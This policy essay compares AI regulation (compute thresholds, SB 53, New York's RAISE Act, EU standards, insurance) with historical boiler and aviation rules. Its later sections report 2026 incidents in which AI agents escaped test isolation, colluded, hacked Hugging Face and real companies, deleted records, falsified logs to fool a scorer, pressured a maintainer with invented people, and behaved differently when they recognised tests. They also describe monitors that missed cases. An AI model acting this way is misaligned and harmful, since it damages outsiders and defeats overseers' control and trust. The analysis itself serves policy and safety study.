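French officials drew a similar line in 1823, when they applied their boiler ordinance only to engines that used steam at more than two atmospheres. But pressure bursts a boiler directly, whereas the number of operations is only a sign of what a model may be able to do. That sign becomes misleading when developers learn to get more ability from each operation.

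### Capable models below the line

That seems to have happened by 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

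According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of the models had used considerably less. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion. The models therefore don't fall below California's threshold merely because Anthropic left reinforcement learning out of the count.

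Some models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the same discussion, thinks the largest Claude models probably used more than 10^26 operations. His estimates are guesses, and they depend partly on whether Anthropic trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A chip can do at least twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, but SB 53 counts every operation equally, so two developers could use the same chips for the same number of days and only one would cross the threshold.

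Nesov also guesses that new methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If so, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations under the old methods could be matched by one that used 10^26. California's law covers only models that use more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover the newer model.

### What SB 53 would still require

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's compute threshold, according to the National Law Review. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company's status as a frontier developer therefore depends on its largest training run, though several of its duties depend on the particular model.

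The table shows how this works for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty under SB 53 | Model above 10^26 | Smaller model from a company that has also trained one above the line | Smaller model from a company that has never crossed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | The company needs a framework, but it need not cover this model | No |
| Publish a report when releasing the model | Yes | No | No |
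| Report critical safety incidents involving the model | Yes | No | No |
| Keep an anonymous channel for staff who report catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes, because the duty falls on the company | No |

If Nesov is right about the largest Claude models, Anthropic is in the middle column for most of its 2026 releases. It must have a framework and a reporting channel, but it could release a leading model below the threshold without the report that SB 53 requires for a larger one. It may publish a report anyway, and its framework may cover all its models, but both would be voluntary.

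Training one model on the outputs of another creates a further gap. California's count of computation includes the original training run and later changes to the model, but does not expressly include the computation used to train a larger "teacher" model or to generate its answers. A company could train a very large model for internal use and sell a smaller one trained on its outputs. The teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, but the smaller model might stay below the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines partly close this gap by counting computation used to generate synthetic training data.

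The California Legislature expected to have to revisit the law's scope. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It does not mention the case Anthropic disclosed, in which a large company at the frontier trains leading models below the law's compute threshold.

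A lower computation threshold would not fix every gap. Mission Local reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) that the state decided OpenAI's Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 computation threshold. But the law's definition of an incident could also have excluded the hack. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators had narrowed some categories to cases that cause actual harm. Under New York's closely related wording, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone would not meet that test, however much computation was used to train them.

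New York has a separate reporting category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. A near miss can therefore go unreported even when officials could learn something useful from it.

### Moving the line

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the law's definitions, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The department cannot change the threshold itself, so changing it requires a new law. The legislature could pass one quickly, but French officials had an easier task when they corrected their boiler test in 1828 because they did not need a legislative vote.

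New York's amended Act, as passed by the legislature, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office can write regulations and ask developers for more information, but the Act does not expressly allow it to change the threshold. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with any amendments it recommends.

The European Commission has more freedom. It can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its abilities and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. The threshold is therefore less decisive in Europe than in California, where a model is either above it or not.

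New York has already changed who its RAISE Act covers, before any developer had to comply. The original Act covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version dropped the cost test, which would have covered fewer models as computation became cheaper. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that legislators also began defining large developers by revenue instead of computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the changes in March 2026, three months after signing the original, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). This is some evidence against lock-in, although legislators can change a law more easily before companies have adapted to it.

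McCandlish proposes lowering the compute threshold. He says Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. He expects the change to bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation than most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors. Smaller developers would still face some extra paperwork, but the strictest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue.

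A lower threshold might soon be outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset only about two years of progress. Each reduction would also cover more weak models from developers who train inefficiently, so companies would report on more models that pose little danger.

Someone can accept all this and still support a threshold. The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine which precautions a developer takes. A threshold used this way needs to catch most dangerous models, but it can also catch some harmless ones, since closer examination would clear them. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation values the present thresholds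 for their clear and limited scope but says the definition of a frontier model needs improvement.

Other single measures have problems too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that this measure leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings differed between models, so small gaps in the index may mean little, but a limit on loss would clearly miss some important improvements.

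Kaplan would combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. These measures assess the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but testers have to know which abilities to look for, and they can test a model only after it is built. A legislature could use both methods. The count would determine who must be ready for testing, and the test results could bring a smaller model under the law.

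Thresholds also matter outside these state laws because some proposed international agreements depend on monitoring the computing clusters big enough to train dangerous models. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures make such agreements much weaker, since a hidden project might need fewer chips than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov answers that inspectors could still watch for very large training runs if the more dangerous abilities require them, even though ordinary leading models no longer do.

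### Duties that name no design

An incident report does not depend on how many operations were used to train a model or how its layers are arranged. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's ordinary limit is 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That period starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding.

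If most developers switched to the kind of system LeCun proposes, they could keep filing the same reports. But the laws would require those reports only if the new system met their other definitions, which, like the compute threshold, might not fit the new design. New York's law covers models "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. Officials might decide that a system trained on video to plan a robot's movements did not qualify, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

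The duty to publish a safety framework is also flexible. The New York State Legislature requires large developers to explain how they identify dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors, secure their models and manage the risks of using them internally. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and acceptable risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

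New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that promises a particular test result therefore sets itself something like a performance rule. But the fines also give a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Officials could enforce every word of a vague framework without making anyone safer, and the same kind of false assurance weakened the steamboat law of 1838.

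New York also requires large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The developers must also register every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the oversight system. These requirements, like the registration letters on aircraft, depend little on how the product works.

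Outsiders may learn less from the reports than officials do. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2028. American aviation officials had a similar policy until Congress ended it in 1934. AI developers have stronger reasons for some secrecy, because a detailed account of a security failure could help someone repeat it. But secrecy can also keep engineers at other companies from learning about faults they need to fix.

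Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. Whether these audits improve safety will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor who can only compare a company's conduct with its own framework will find violations of the framework but won't assess whether its requirements are too weak. Steamboat inspectors had no official criteria until Congress set them in 1852.

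Supporters of starting with transparency expect the early reports to supply some of the missing criteria. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws while officials check what companies tell them. Brookings similarly describes the law as a way to learn without freezing the technology. The argument is persuasive for the models and incidents the reports cover, but a law can't produce evidence about those outside its definitions.

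California is already considering stricter rules. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Under the proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. One of the report's advisers was Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal for licensed private regulators resembles a new California scheme for independent organisations that check AI systems. The recommendations are not law. They came less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, so the state had little time to collect evidence from the reports required by SB 53. The governor's office instead cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test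 environments and attacked outside platforms.

### Europe waits for its standards

The EU sets broad duties in law and leaves the engineering details to technical standards. If a company follows an approved European standard, the law presumes that it meets the matching legal requirement. If no such standard exists, the company has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate, and regulators may disagree after it has built the product.

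In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

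The missing standards were a major reason for the delay, but when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it also cited the slow appointment of national authorities to enforce the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause. They had an interest in lighter regulation, but it is also fair for a company to complain when it doesn't know how officials will judge its product.

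People who favour waiting can cite this case, because legislators wrote "appropriate" into a statute before engineers had agreed how to measure it, and then had to postpone the requirement. But changing technology may not be the main reason the standards were late. The committees had to cover very different uses, from ranking job applicants to helping diagnose disease, and reach agreement among many companies and countries. Those difficulties would remain even if every system used the same kind of network.

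The EU imposed duties on general-purpose models before formal standards were ready. The duties began in August 2025, a few weeks after independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice describing how developers could comply. Companies subject to the high-risk rules, by contrast, were left waiting for formal standards. The code covered far fewer companies than those rules, which probably made it easier to write, but it suggests that a temporary standard can let a legal duty begin on time.

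### What insurers ask for

Fire insurers wrote New York's wiring rules of 1881 and could refuse to cover owners who ignored them. A few insurers now set conditions for AI in a similar way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The company combines audits against the standard with insurance for losses that the agents cause. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses AI models and arranges cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when a model performs worse than expected.

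Both companies earn more if customers believe that their checks make AI safer. Comparing losses at insured and uninsured companies that use AI for similar work would give better evidence, but the comparison would have to account for the fact that careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance. The records of the British boiler insurers raise the same difficulty.

Some other insurers have excluded the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion may make a business more careful, because the business would have to pay for the harm itself, but it doesn't specify what to fix, as the wiring rules did when they set how far apart owners had to put the wires.

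The new insurers also have much less experience of serious losses. They can test how often an AI customer-service agent gives wrong answers and estimate what those answers will cost. They have no comparable record for catastrophes, which New York's Act defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A boiler explosion usually damaged one policyholder's factory, while thousands of policyholders may depend on the same AI model. If that model fails, an insurer that covers many of them could face all their claims at once.

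## Where the comparison with boilers, wiring and aircraft fails

Besides the risk of thousands of claims at once, AI differs from boilers, wiring and aircraft in how people can test it, what they can measure and how fast it changes. Some of these differences count against setting standards early, and others count against waiting.

### Many small explosions

In Britain, 904 recorded boiler explosions killed 1,565 people between 1800 and 1869, an average of fewer than two deaths per explosion. Each explosion happened in one place and was obvious to anyone nearby, and engineers could compare the wreckage with that of many others.

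AI systems may not fail one at a time, as boilers, wiring and aircraft tend to, because every copy of a model has the same faults. Some failures could also be too large for anyone to learn from, as Russell fears.

But having many accidents does not guarantee that people learn from them. Parliament provided for official inquiries only after all these explosions, whereas investigators found the Comet's weakness after two crashes. Developers can also look for failures on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July 2026 and disclosed the next day that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so learning from smaller failures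 had apparently not been enough to prevent the break-in.

AI failures are also easier to miss than explosions. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had entered outside systems in January. Its first search had covered about 141,000 test records but not that case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Such records let investigators rerun an accident under different conditions, which boiler engineers could never do. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they were given. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. AI developers may be able to learn more from each accident than the Comet's investigators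 could, since those investigators had to wear out a whole fuselage to run one experiment.

### Tests that the machine can recognise

A boiler performs the same in a pressure test whether or not anyone is watching. Some truck engines and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road, but only because their makers had programmed them to. An AI model may detect that it is being tested without any such programming.

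This can distort the result in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or do something harmful because it concludes that nothing around it is real. When AISI replayed its own 2026 incident for a report that October, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but they more often said that they were being tested. In one of Anthropic's reconstructions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent. But when Anthropic simulated its most serious incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour there is weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

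AI agents can also tamper with the evidence themselves, whereas on a steamboat a person had to overload the safety valve. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face break-in for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records they checked, though only on a small scale. The agents' written reasoning suggests they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators.

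The cold-water test missed some weaknesses in boilers, so insurers also sent people to look inside. AI developers can likewise add checks that look less like tests. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI still warns that models' awareness of being tested limits what it can conclude from its alignment results. Developers can also monitor models during real work, but they may catch a harmful action only after it has begun.

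The difference therefore weakens performance rules most, since they depend on a test. It weakens a duty to report accidents less, as long as somebody notices the accident and records it honestly.

### Nothing like a pressure gauge

Engineers could set safety margins in units of pressure and load. A steamboat inspector could test a boiler at one and a half times its working pressure and infer that it would probably hold at the lower pressure. Nobody can test a model's honesty this way, because honesty has no agreed unit and no known breaking point. Operation counts and pretraining loss are exact numbers, but neither measures what a model will try to do.

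OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documents for large training runs, but acknowledges that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability.

Engineers in the older fields also had to develop some of their measurements. Physicists in Paris measured the temperature of high-pressure steam because officials needed it for a rule, and American researchers turned pilots' complaints about heavy controls into limits on control force in pounds. This suggests that researchers might eventually find useful measures for AI. But unlike a pound of force, which is the same on every aircraft, a score on an honesty test may mean something different if the model recognises the test.

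An inspector could check some precautions without knowing how to measure a model's intentions. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for one out of bounds.

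### Months instead of decades

French boiler rules lasted between 15 and 27 years before the government replaced them, but a judgement about AI can go out of date within a few generations of models, which may be only months apart. In an example from AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had allowed agents onto the open internet during some hacking tests because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

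Anthropic also had trouble keeping up. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent for faults such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating, and reinstated those only after repairing them.

These cases also show that developers can correct some mistakes quickly. A company can put a new monitor on many copies of a model at once, whereas a factory owner had to stop work and alter each boiler. Developers can also choose to slow down, but a company that does so alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic wants a mechanism for companies to slow down together.

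Rapid change is therefore a stronger argument against putting technical details in a statute than against putting them in rules that officials can revise themselves, as officials at the US Aeronautics Branch did.

### Is AI having its small accidents first?

AI can repeat the useful part of the boiler's history only if serious but survivable accidents come before any catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 may be such accidents. All of them happened during tests of models' hacking abilities, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

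In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked so they could cheat it. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway.

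Anthropic's four incidents involved four Claude models. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an error left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. In one case, the model recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the exercise included it, and deleted some of the company's records.

AISI found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people's vigilance.

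These incidents only partly support Hanson's expectation of early warnings. Anthropic traced its incidents to two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and had already described milder forms of both in earlier models. But its tests before release did not reveal how severe the faults had become. Knowing about the faults did not prevent the incidents, just as engineers' knowledge of cracks in lap joints did not prevent the Grover explosion.

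The investigations were also limited. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It revised that view after further experiments, much as American officials had to withdraw their first explanation of the Rockne crash. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not cover its planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants later investigations to examine whether a developer's fixes address the root causes, and that this could take weeks or months.

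### What changed, and why

Some changes followed directly from the incidents, while others only happened at about the same time.

| Change in 2026 | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments and moves staff to security (April) | None, since it had not yet discovered any of them |
| OpenAI stops its most advanced models from running code in its research systems, then restores this in stages (July onwards) | Direct: OpenAI says it acted immediately after the break-in |
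| Anthropic searches its records, pauses some tests and adds live monitoring (July and August) | Direct: OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, which found the incidents |
| AISI starts tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (August) | Direct: AISI cites its own incident |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced in August) | Partial: OpenAI also cites a new model's hacking ability |
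| OpenAI adopts a voluntary framework for reporting misbehaviour (September) | Unclear |
| OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors (16 November) | Unclear: OpenAI cites an earlier White House accord |
| California sues OpenAI (16 November) | Direct: the state had been investigating the break-in |

The dates of the last two changes can be misleading. OpenAI signed the agreements on the day California sued it, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to bring in outside evaluators, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of that promise, because Altman had offered evaluators the same access as employees.

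The cause of OpenAI's wider monitoring is better documented. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's monitors had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. The company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. On 7 August it concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and began monitoring all of that model's work with tools, so the break-in alone does not explain the whole expansion. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described several layers of checks, from detectors inside the model to human responders, which the company tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

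Nobody has shown how much harm the new monitors prevent. Anthropic tested its own monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate set that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case because Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated.

California opened a formal investigation, then demanded information from OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state's lawsuit accuses the company of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company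 give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

The suit relies on existing law, so it does not create a safety standard for the industry, though a court could impose requirements on one company. The California governor's proposed baseline standards would go further but are not yet law.

### Warnings in time, or rules after harm?

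An optimist can point to the speed of the response. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and in it urged other developers to search their own records. Within six weeks of that disclosure, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had begun changing how they ran tests. Britain took 65 years to get from its first parliamentary advice on steamship boilers to a law on factory boiler explosions. If AI developers and governments turn the new practices into binding standards before anything worse happens, the incidents of 2026 will have served as warnings.

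A pessimist can answer that even organisations with specialist safety staff took these precautions only after their agents had attacked outsiders. Some of the danger was new, because OpenAI's agents escaped partly through a previously unknown software flaw. But people already knew how to watch an agent while it worked and tell it which systems were off limits. They had not consistently done both, much as owners of early boilers neglected precautions that engineers had recommended.

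The pessimist's account fits the order of events better, since most of the new precautions followed an accident. But that order doesn't show that they came too late, because the known damage was limited. Many of the precautions remain voluntary and expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and a company under pressure from competitors could spend less.
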